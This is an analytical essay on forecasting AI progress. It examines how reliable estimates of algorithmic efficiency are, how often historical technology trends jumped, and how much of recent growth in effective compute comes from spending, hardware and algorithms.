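Computer scientists have improved other algorithms for much longer. In 2013, Grace surveyed fields including chess, Go and physics simulation. Hernandez and Brown quote her conclusion that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as hardware, usually in small steps that formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Grace considered her figures optimistic because people notice and measure the problems they are making progress on.

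Integer programming, which businesses use for tasks such as scheduling, has one of the longest records of algorithmic progress. Companies sell software versions with known release dates, so researchers can run old and new versions on the same machine. On a set of 1,892 problems, the time needed to find solutions halved every 13 months for 21 years. The head of one of those companies designed the test and had an obvious interest in a good result.

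A later study by Koch and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues summarise, found much slower progress. Software from 2020 was about 50 times faster than software from around 2001, which means that running time halved every three years or more. The greatest advance was on problems that the old software could not finish, so no speedup can be calculated for them. Hernandez and Brown raised the same difficulty about new capabilities.

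The widest survey is by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, who examined more than 100 families of algorithms in 2021. Many had barely improved in decades, while others had improved enormously. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent of families had improved faster than hardware. A forecaster could not assume any particular rate for a family picked at random. Machine learning attracts far more money and researchers than most fields, so it is not a random pick, but its rapid gains could still slow.

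### A steady rate is not a well-known rate

*From AGI to ASI* says algorithmic efficiency improved steadily and exponentially over the last decade. The evidence for this is moderate. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate had changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, and only 2017 showed a pronounced difference. Their data were too sparse to detect smaller changes. Estimates for 2023–2025 are higher than those for earlier years, which could mean progress has sped up, but the estimation methods also changed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes that progress was steady and attributes most of the gain to a couple of large changes whose benefit grew with scale.

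Researchers can measure capability and, roughly, compute, but they have to infer algorithmic progress from the capability gains that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists estimate technical progress, as the growth in output left after accounting for growth in measured inputs. Even a perfectly smooth capability trend would not be enough to determine the rate of algorithmic progress, because if compute and algorithms both improve at constant rates, many different combinations of their contributions fit the same trend.

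The next table shows this with the equation C = k ln F + b, assuming that capability grows by 0.55 units a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found, and that compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

| Assumed k | Growth due to compute | Growth due to algorithms | Implied yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.5× |
| 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 5.9× |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22× |

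All three rows describe the same history and give the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year. The forecasts differ only if that growth changes. If it stopped and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, capability would rise by 0.25 units a year in the first row and 0.37 in the last. Efficiency estimates that differ sixfold would then give rates of progress that differ by a factor of about 1.5.

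## How often trends jump, and how far a jump moves a forecast

Trend extrapolation can fail when a technology jumps, gaining at once what would have taken many years at the earlier rate. A forecaster therefore needs to know how often such jumps have happened and how many years of error one would cause in a forecast.

### Measuring a jump in years

Suppose a quantity grows G-fold a year until a single invention multiplies it by k. At the old rate, the same gain would have taken

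$$\text{size of the jump in years} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln G}$$

Explosives are an extreme example. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the best explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful as TNT. The atomic bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful. If the old trend was fourfold growth per thousand years, the jump from 2 to 4,500 equals about 5,600 years of progress. AI Impacts (2015) puts it at about 7,000 years. If the old trend was linear, the same jump equals about three million years, so the size of a jump depends heavily on which curve the researcher expected to continue.

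A jump of a given size equals fewer years of progress on a faster trend. A thousandfold improvement would take about 5,000 years at the old rate for explosives, but 6.3 years at threefold a year, which may be the rate for algorithmic efficiency.

### What AI Impacts found in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019), an investigation that began by 2015, examined 38 trends, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and worked out how many years early the record had come. They counted a record at least ten years early as a discontinuity, and one more than a hundred years early as a large discontinuity. Grace then judged which jumps were "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Much of the historical data is sparse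 and noisy, so the results depend a good deal on that judgement.

Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends (32 per cent) had at least one. The table lists seven of the events.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
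| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A copper-oxide superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

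The 32 per cent figure is probably too high for a trend picked at random, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps. Discover reports that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound. The trends averaged about one large, robust jump each per thousand years over the full length of the records, which would put the chance of one during a ten-year forecast at about 1 per cent. That could be too low for modern technology, because most of the jumps came after 1800, although better records may explain part of the increase.

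A forecaster could have seen some of these jumps coming. Aeroplanes got faster gradually, but they could not hold the record for a non-stop Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners, so many years of gradual progress in aeroplane speed appeared in the record all at once. Missiles were bound to produce a jump, because a ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight and must travel at about 7,000 knots to coast across even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. Grace points out that anyone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

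Other jumps came from new physics, and extending an old trend would not have helped predict them. Nuclear fission gave access to far more energy than any chemical reaction, and physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. The atomic bomb also took an enormous investment. One commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that physics alone does not explain the bomb's suddenness, since somebody also had to scale up uranium and plutonium production, but another disagrees.

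A few jumps happened because someone decided to pay for an extreme. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, apparently to frighten Parisians, but it had a small payload and poor accuracy. Jumps like these are common when the trend measures a single feature of a product. The 16 trends of that type averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the rest. None of the six trends that tracked a product's overall performance had a large jump. Effective compute and broad capability scores are more like measures of overall performance than of a single feature, which is mildly reassuring for AI forecasters, though six trends is a very small sample.

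Jumps also tended to come with a new growth rate. Growth changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors went from rising by 0.41 degrees a year to rising by 5.7 around the time of the 1987 jump. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking. If the link is real, a forecaster who sees a jump shouldn't assume that growth will return to its old rate.

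Two of the 38 trends concerned AI. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and none in the error rate of image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012, although it had only two years of earlier competition results to compare AlexNet with. On a trend that grows threefold a year, though, a ten-year jump is a 59,000-fold gain, so an invention could transform the field without producing one.

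### The transformer

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. During training, it can process all the words of a passage in parallel, while the most common earlier designs processed them one at a time.

The evidence on the transformer concerns the computation needed to predict text to a fixed standard. Ho and colleagues found one pronounced change of rate, in 2017, which roughly matches the transformer's arrival, though their data were sparse. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* identifies two main improvements whose benefit grew with scale, the larger of which is the move to the transformer.

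An invention of that kind changes the slope of a trend more than its level. Suppose a new design saves computation in proportion to the fifth root of the size of the training run. The saving is then four times as large for a run a thousand times larger. If developers increase physical compute 3.6-fold a year, the saving grows by 29 per cent a year without any further invention.

On this evidence, the transformer seems to have changed how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, perhaps with a modest jump at the start. At the 2.7-fold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a ten-year jump would have required an immediate 20,000-fold saving in compute. All the inventions of the period together have saved far less than that in small training runs. Epoch AI's capability index cannot help settle this because its extended version begins in December 2021.

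### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's index, which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, shows a jump and a change of slope at about that time.

The highest score before September 2024 was 130.0, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, released that month, a score of 136.6 (90 per cent interval 133.0 to 138.0). Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so the old trend would have reached about 131.4 in September. o1-mini was therefore about ten months ahead of the trend, or between 3 and 13 months if the interval is right. OpenAI's full o1 scored 142.7 in December, about 1.6 years ahead of the old trend.

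The faster growth after the jump soon mattered more than the jump itself. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by 14 points a year, 8 points a year faster than the scores of models without reasoning. That difference adds up to o1-mini's initial lead in about eight months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked this on four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data and scoring each on how well it predicted later results. Separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning did best on three measures: the capability index, the logarithm of METR's task time horizon and a combined score for mathematics. On these, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside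 tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

The finding may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. The data also don't show which change was responsible, because developers began to use more computation per answer, more training by reward and longer written reasoning within the same few months. Several other accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so the current growth rate is uncertain.

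An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. It fits two straight lines to the record scores, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it. When Epoch resampled the data, the date of the break ranged from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch forced the two lines to meet, so the method can't represent a jump. A jump in September 2024 could therefore have shifted the estimated break earlier. Epoch also did not compare the result with smooth exponential growth.

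Whenever the acceleration began, a forecast that extended the old slope of 8.3 points a year would have been too low. The best score in April 2024 was about 127, so the old slope gives 141 for November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month, and OpenAI's o1 had passed 141 eleven months earlier.

The trend may have changed again since. Globaia, a second-hand source, reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. It also reports that METR thought the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

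### DeepSeek's cheap models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, a month later. Their low cost alarmed investors, and technology shares fell sharply. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied in an essay that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* quotes the calculation:

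1. The cost of a given level of capability had been falling about 4-fold a year.
2. The leading American models were about a year old, so a new model of equal quality should cost 3 to 4 times less.
3. V3 was worse than those models, by an amount worth about a factor of two in training.
4. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8, so a V3 that cost an eighth as much would be on trend.

Epoch AI's estimates of training computation match this almost exactly, with 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 2.7 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a ratio of 7.9. But Epoch AI based its Claude figure on a remark in the same essay about the model's cost, so the match is only partly independent. The V3 figure is more reliable, because DeepSeek published the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on.

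The weakest step is the claim that V3 was worse. V3 scored 133.1 on the index, between the Claude 3.5 Sonnet versions released in June 2024 (130.0) and October 2024 (134.3). Its task time horizon was about 18 minutes, nearly the same as the June version's.

If V3 equalled the June model, the whole eightfold saving counts as progress. Amodei, as quoted in BGR, put DeepSeek 7 to 10 months behind American models of similar performance. Over that time, a 4-fold yearly trend would cut costs by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. The remaining factor of 2.5 to 3.6 equals 8 to 11 months of progress on that trend, so V3 was less than a year ahead even on this less favourable reading. V3 was not ahead of the trend for models catching up with earlier ones, whose median rate of 16-fold a year gives a saving of 5-fold to 10-fold over the same months.

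In a passage that Willison quotes, Amodei also noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a better model than the original GPT-4 and cost users a tenth as much. He told ChinaTalk that many people who reacted to DeepSeek had missed the earlier drops in cost. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend American controls on chip exports, but the published figures broadly support him.

DeepSeek did not advance the capability frontier. R1 scored 139.7, three points below OpenAI's o1 from the month before. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that the essay passed over R1-Zero, an experimental version that the team behind the ARC-AGI tests considered much more important than R1. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero to reason using only rewards, without worked examples to copy. This method may have been an advance, but it would not show up in a cost trend.

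### Technology costs as a random walk

So far each case has needed its own analysis. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead asked how wrong a simple extrapolation usually turns out to be. They modelled the cost p of a technology as a random walk with drift:

$$\ln p_t = \ln p_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks are permanent, so if an invention makes the cost fall unusually far in one year, later progress starts from the new level and the cost does not drift back to the old trend line.

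A forecaster who estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead will make an error, in logarithms, with a variance of about

$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The τ term comes from new shocks, which partly cancel each other out. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the average rate, μ, from limited data. It grows with the square of the horizon because the same error in μ repeats every year, and it is the larger term once the horizon is longer than the period the data cover.

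Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. From each past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good years tend to follow good years. Once they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well. Cost trends sometimes changed, but not by enough or often enough to make forecasting useless.

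An invented example shows the size of error to expect. Suppose efficiency has grown 3-fold a year, yearly shocks have a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, and a forecaster has data on m = 10 yearly changes and looks τ = 5 years ahead. The central forecast is a gain of 3⁵, or 243-fold. The variance of the forecast error is 0.25 × (5 + 2.5) = 1.875, so its standard deviation is 1.37. That corresponds to a factor of e^1.37, or about 3.9, so the one-standard-deviation range runs from 62-fold to 955-fold. Efficiency growing 3-fold a year takes about 1.2 years to improve by a factor of 3.9.

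Two corrections widen the range. First, a forecaster also has to estimate σ from the data, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 9/7 here. Second, good years tend to cluster, which raises the expected squared error further. With both corrections, one standard deviation is a factor of about 7.5, or 1.8 years.

The error also depends on σ. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. Their two formulas relating σ to the rate of improvement give a σ of about 0.54 or 0.85 for threefold yearly growth, a faster rate than any in their sample. With a σ of 0.85 and without the two corrections, the error in the example grows to a factor of 10, or 2.1 years.

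Their test also slightly favored extrapolation. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. They chose which to drop using the full records, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. However, they report that leaving out different sets of data changed the basic results little.

More production data would not have improved the forecasts much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares extrapolation over time with Wright's law, which ties cost to the total number of units ever made. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

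### From a surprise to a date

A forecast date moves by exactly the size of the jump in years. The wait for effective compute to grow from E₀ to the required R is ln(R/E₀)/ln G. An unforeseen gain of factor k turns E₀ into kE₀, so the date comes forward by

$$\frac{\ln(R/E_0)}{\ln G} - \frac{\ln(R/kE_0)}{\ln G} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln G}$$

Because R cancels out, a forecaster who doesn't know how much computation AGI needs can still calculate how far a breakthrough would move the date, as long as the breakthrough doesn't change the growth rate and is smaller than the remaining gap.

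The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for growth in effective compute (10.7-fold a year) and in physical compute alone (3.6-fold).

| Unforeseen gain | Shift at 10.7-fold a year | Shift at 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 100-fold | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 1,000-fold | 2.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 5.8 years | 10.8 years |

Ordinary surprises should not move the forecast date, because the measured growth rate already includes past ones. In the trends AI Impacts studied, large, robust jumps accounted on average for 16 per cent of all progress on a logarithmic scale. Only a gain that is bigger or earlier than the trend implies counts as k.

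A wrong growth rate eventually throws a forecast off by more than a missed jump does, because the error compounds. If a forecaster misses a tenfold gain at the start but gets the growth rate right, the forecast stays too low by a factor of ten. If a forecaster expects 10.7-fold growth a year and gets 3.6-fold, the forecast is too high by a factor of about 3 after one year and about 26 after three.

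| Years ahead | Error from missing a tenfold gain | Error from the wrong rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 | 10-fold | 9-fold |
| 5 | 10-fold | 230-fold |
| 10 | 10-fold | 54,000-fold |

The error in the date also grows with the distance to AGI. The wrong rate puts the date 2.5 years too early if AGI needs a thousand times today's effective compute, and 5 years too early if it needs a million times as much. Cotra's 2020 report made this kind of mistake about the rate of algorithmic progress. The acceleration of 2024 is therefore a more serious problem for forecasters than the first reasoning models' initial lead of about ten months.

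### What past data cannot rule out

One good reply from sceptics is that people can always find a measure that looks smooth in hindsight. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. Nuclear weapons were not a clear advance when measured by explosive power per dollar. The scale of a capability index is also partly a choice. *General capability* compares Epoch AI's index with IQ, where a gain of 15 points need not mean the same thing at every level. A bend in the index may therefore reflect the scale as well as the models.

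The same freedom to choose a measure helps people who want to find jumps, since they can pick a narrow feature such as the altitude of a shell. Choosing a measure in advance to suit the forecast's purpose limits both sides. For example, a city preparing for air raids in 1945 needed to know the power of a single bomb, and the atomic bomb was a jump on that measure whatever units someone chooses later.

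The other reply, that past data cannot put a ceiling on k, is harder to answer. A statistician in 1940 could have fitted a thousand years of data on explosives perfectly and still have given a 2,000-fold gain almost no chance. In the invented example above, a millionfold surprise is ten standard deviations from the forecast. Its calculated probability is almost zero only because the model assumes that shocks follow a normal distribution, which makes extreme values very rare. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme errors were more common than their model predicts, but most of their records cover only 10 to 40 years, too short to reveal something that happens once in a thousand years.

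Software may also be more prone to jumps than older technologies. Grace (2015) lists the reasons some observers give: a single insight can transform a program, the insight can be used without building a factory, intelligence may rest on a few simple ideas, and AI could speed up its own development. These arguments are about what could happen, and none of the AI cases since 2012 comes close to a millionfold gain in a single jump.

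If such a gain did come, a forecast based on a million-fold gap would fall from 5.8 years to zero. A forecaster who wants to allow for that possibility has to choose its probability by judgement. A 1 per cent chance each year adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a decade.

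## Whether efficiency gains dominate AI progress

The second premise in the case against forecasting is that efficiency gains contribute more to AI progress than predictable inputs such as spending. Dividing recent growth in effective compute among its sources tests this directly, but the shares don't show whether algorithms would have improved as much if spending on computation had stayed flat.

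### Shares of recent growth

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the share of its growth credited to each factor depends on how the growth is split. Suppose physical compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which takes effective compute from 1 to 15. Counting physical compute first credits 4 units of the growth to compute and 10 to algorithms. Counting algorithms first credits 2 units to algorithms and 12 to compute. Splitting the growth by logarithms credits 59 per cent to compute and 41 per cent to algorithms in either order.

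In figures updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and the price-performance of AI chips has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the last two rates gives 5.2, close to the estimated growth in compute, although the figures cover different periods.

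Part of the rise in cost comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that since 2018 the length of a run has grown 1.53-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. If costs rise 3.5-fold a year and run length grows 1.53-fold, the hourly cost of the hardware rises about 2.3-fold a year.

The table uses four annual rates of improvement in algorithmic efficiency. The 3-fold rate is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The 10-fold rate is the best guess in Epoch AI's essay on software progress, and the 2-fold and 50-fold rates are the ends of that essay's interval.

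| Source of growth | Yearly growth | Share if algorithms gain 2× | 3× | 10× | 50× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on more hardware | 2.3× | 35% | 30% | 21% | 15% |
| Spending on longer runs | 1.53× | 18% | 15% | 11% | 8% |
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 17% | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | varies | 30% | 40% | 58% | 70% |

The first two rows are spending, which is neither a hardware nor an algorithmic efficiency gain. Hardware and algorithmic gains together exceed growth in spending if algorithms improve by more than 3.5/1.49, or about 2.35-fold, a year. Most estimates are above that, so efficiency gains probably do dominate recent growth, though only narrowly if algorithms improve 3-fold a year.

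Cheaper hardware contributes little to this result, at most about a sixth of the total in the table and about a quarter of the growth in physical compute. Its contribution is similarly small over a longer period. Epoch AI estimates that training compute rose about a billionfold between AlexNet in 2012 and xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. If price-performance had improved 1.49-fold a year throughout, it would explain a factor of about 160.

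In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* attributed about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to larger scale. Scale grew through both extra spending and cheaper chips, so this older estimate doesn't measure the share due to spending alone and doesn't necessarily contradict the table.

The shares can also change if spending grows more slowly while technology keeps improving at the same rate. Training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, and the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate while chips kept improving 1.49-fold a year, spending would grow about 1.7-fold a year. With algorithms still improving 3-fold a year, efficiency gains would then make up about three-quarters of the total.

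Epoch AI notes that overall compute growth could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer and developers don't compensate by using more chips. Budget growth shows little sign of slowing so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports in November 2026 that compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI.

### Two answers from the same chess programs

In chess, people can measure hardware and software progress separately by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Hippke ran such experiments for *Measuring hardware overhang* and found that the modern program Stockfish plays as well on a 1994 desktop processor as the supercomputer Deep Blue did when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

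Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, used Hippke's data in the debate over *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He compared Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8. He chose Stockfish 8 because later versions contain a neural network, and a test of how they play would not include the computation used to train it.

With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 championship using about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used. With modern hardware, it could have won for far less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on computation. On a logarithmic scale, hardware therefore accounts for at least 64 per cent of the combined saving.

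But at the level of play reached by 2015, software looks decisive, because Christiano judged that nobody could get the old programs to play that well just by giving them more computation. The gap between old and new programs is also hard to measure. In a trial reported in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the old program Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games it played against Stockfish on a modern computer, which doesn't show whether the difference in strength is large or enormous.

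Another participant in the debate suggested a formula that explains the reversal. In the simplified version, with the constants left out, a program's rating depends on compute C and on time t, which stands for better software:

$$\text{rating} = \ln(\ln C) + t$$

If compute grows exponentially, so that C = eᵗ, the rating rises at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{t} + 1$$

The 1/t term comes from compute and the 1 from software. Compute accounts for two-thirds of the progress at t = 0.5 and a fifth at t = 4. Both inputs keep growing at the same pace, but each further increase in compute adds less to the rating. The participant guessed this from the shape of Hippke's graph and expected other problems to behave differently.

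How much of the progress in computer chess came from software therefore depends on which comparison is used. The 1995 comparison suits forecasts of how cheaply someone could match an existing system. The 2015 comparison, in which better software was necessary, is more relevant to predicting when programs will reach a new level.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a similar finding for language models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

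The team first ran ablations, undoing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more computation the model needed to reach the same standard. Most of the improvements they tested on a small transformer each reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the switch to transformers from an earlier design called the LSTM, reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the individual reductions would have given 21.7-fold, so their effects partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes that the team did not test brings the total to about 76-fold.

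The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. A transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale | Share of the total logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
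| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes studied | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The second row is a correction to earlier training advice. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to increase model size faster than the amount of training text. A 2022 DeepMind study found that the two should grow in equal proportion. The old advice did little harm in small training runs but more in larger ones.

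The changes in the first two rows account for 88 per cent of the estimated gain, and both save more computation in larger runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period might amount to only about a 20-fold gain. The paper compares this with a 32-fold hardware gain from ten years of Moore's law, defined here as a doubling of efficiency every two years.

This is a problem for anyone who treats algorithmic efficiency as a separate factor. Suppose developers keep training transformers of one fixed design, a "mixture of experts" in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. They invent nothing, but they increase compute 4.1-fold a year. Their algorithmic efficiency still appears to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but it stays at a constant factor of two when measured against an ordinary transformer.

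*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of this dependence. The usual accounting multiplies algorithmic quality A by training compute T to get capability. The paper proposes an alternative:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If A is 1,000 and T is 100, capability is 100 × 100, or 10,000. Raising A to a million doesn't increase capability, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. But raising T tenfold increases capability a hundredfold. The usual accounting would attribute half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, to algorithmic progress, even though the algorithms hadn't changed.

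The evidence for this dependence on scale is still thin. Epoch AI's essay points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate at 2023 scale extends a measured trend by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling up LSTMs than transformers, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* says that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The paper's total efficiency gain is 6.5 times smaller than the one it tries to explain, and better data could account for the missing part. Scale-dependent algorithms also can't easily explain the observation in Epoch's February 2026 essay that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

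### Compute growth and research labour

Efficiency gains that depend on scale do not establish the direction of causation between compute growth and algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms for large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, with less compute they might have worked on other algorithms and found larger efficiency gains for small models.

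Carl Shulman, a researcher who defended compute-based forecasting in the debate over Yudkowsky's essay, also thinks that software adapts to the available hardware. He compares the inputs to research. Over the history of AI, compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour devoted to AI and its supporting software has grown by only a few. More compute improves AI directly, and it also helps researchers make better software, for example by letting them run more experiments or refine how a chess program judges positions. It also makes algorithms that need a lot of computation worth developing. Shulman concludes that growth in compute explains more of the progress than growth in labour does.

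One participant objected that Shulman was comparing the wrong things. A research team of constant size still makes discoveries every year, so algorithms can improve greatly even if labour doesn't grow. Labour determines how fast algorithms improve, while how good they are now depends on all the work done so far.

Shulman agreed that when two inputs rise together, it is hard to tell from that trend alone which matters more. He thought other evidence could separate their effects, including tests of old software on new machines and the effects of sudden changes in hardware, such as the end of Dennard scaling. In his reading of this evidence, hardware accounted for the larger share of progress on a logarithmic scale, especially if software gains that follow from better hardware are credited to hardware.

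Even if he is right, his argument would not support the premise that efficiency gains dominate AI progress. It concerns total compute, which has recently grown mostly because of spending. If many algorithmic gains also follow from growth in compute, some of the progress attributed to algorithms in the earlier table should be attributed to spending.

A defender of Shulman's position suggested that each algorithm improves with more compute only within a certain range, beyond which returns fall steeply. In his view, the main benefit of a new algorithm is that it widens this range, so he would credit most of the resulting progress to the additional compute that can then be used effectively.

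The participant who had objected to the labour comparison replied that this undermines the idea of effective compute. If the old algorithm has stopped improving, no realistic amount of computation would let it match the new one, so nobody can state the new algorithm's advantage as a fixed multiplier.

The language-model experiments partly support both sides. The transformer changed how performance grows with computation, as Cannell says important advances tend to do. But most of its advantage appeared only when developers spent more on training, which fits Shulman's view.

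When algorithmic efficiency gains depend on scale, the split of credit between compute and algorithms depends on which is assumed to improve first, even if gains are measured in logarithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates the algorithmic gain at about 20-fold for 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. For the same start and end points, algorithms account for 37 per cent of the total logarithmic gain if compute is increased first, but 13 per cent if modern algorithms are adopted first, while the training run is still small.

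### Whether algorithmic research needs large experiments

Spending also affects algorithmic progress through the experiments researchers can afford. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much computation it took to develop each of 36 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Half would have been possible with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight H100 chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 1,800 times as much computation as training GPT-2.

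Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. If a few inventions supply most of the gain, the effect of a limit depends heavily on which half of the innovations it would have blocked. The resources needed for innovations that required significant amounts also doubled every year.

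Companies' budgets suggest that experiments are important. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. At all three, less than half of research and development spending on compute went to the training runs that produced the released models. The rest includes experiments at various scales. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that both Chinese companies spend much more on experimental compute than on final runs, even though a company that can copy the leaders should need fewer experiments.

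These budgets show what companies choose to buy, which could be more than they need. But companies have practical reasons to run large experiments. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ideas that fail at small scale can also work at large scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, so a researcher limited to small models might have dropped the idea.

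Economists describe this question with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between compute and labour is high, more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is close to zero, adding one without the other achieves little. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this elasticity from data on AI companies. In its main model, compute and labour replace each other easily, but in a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the elasticity is about zero.

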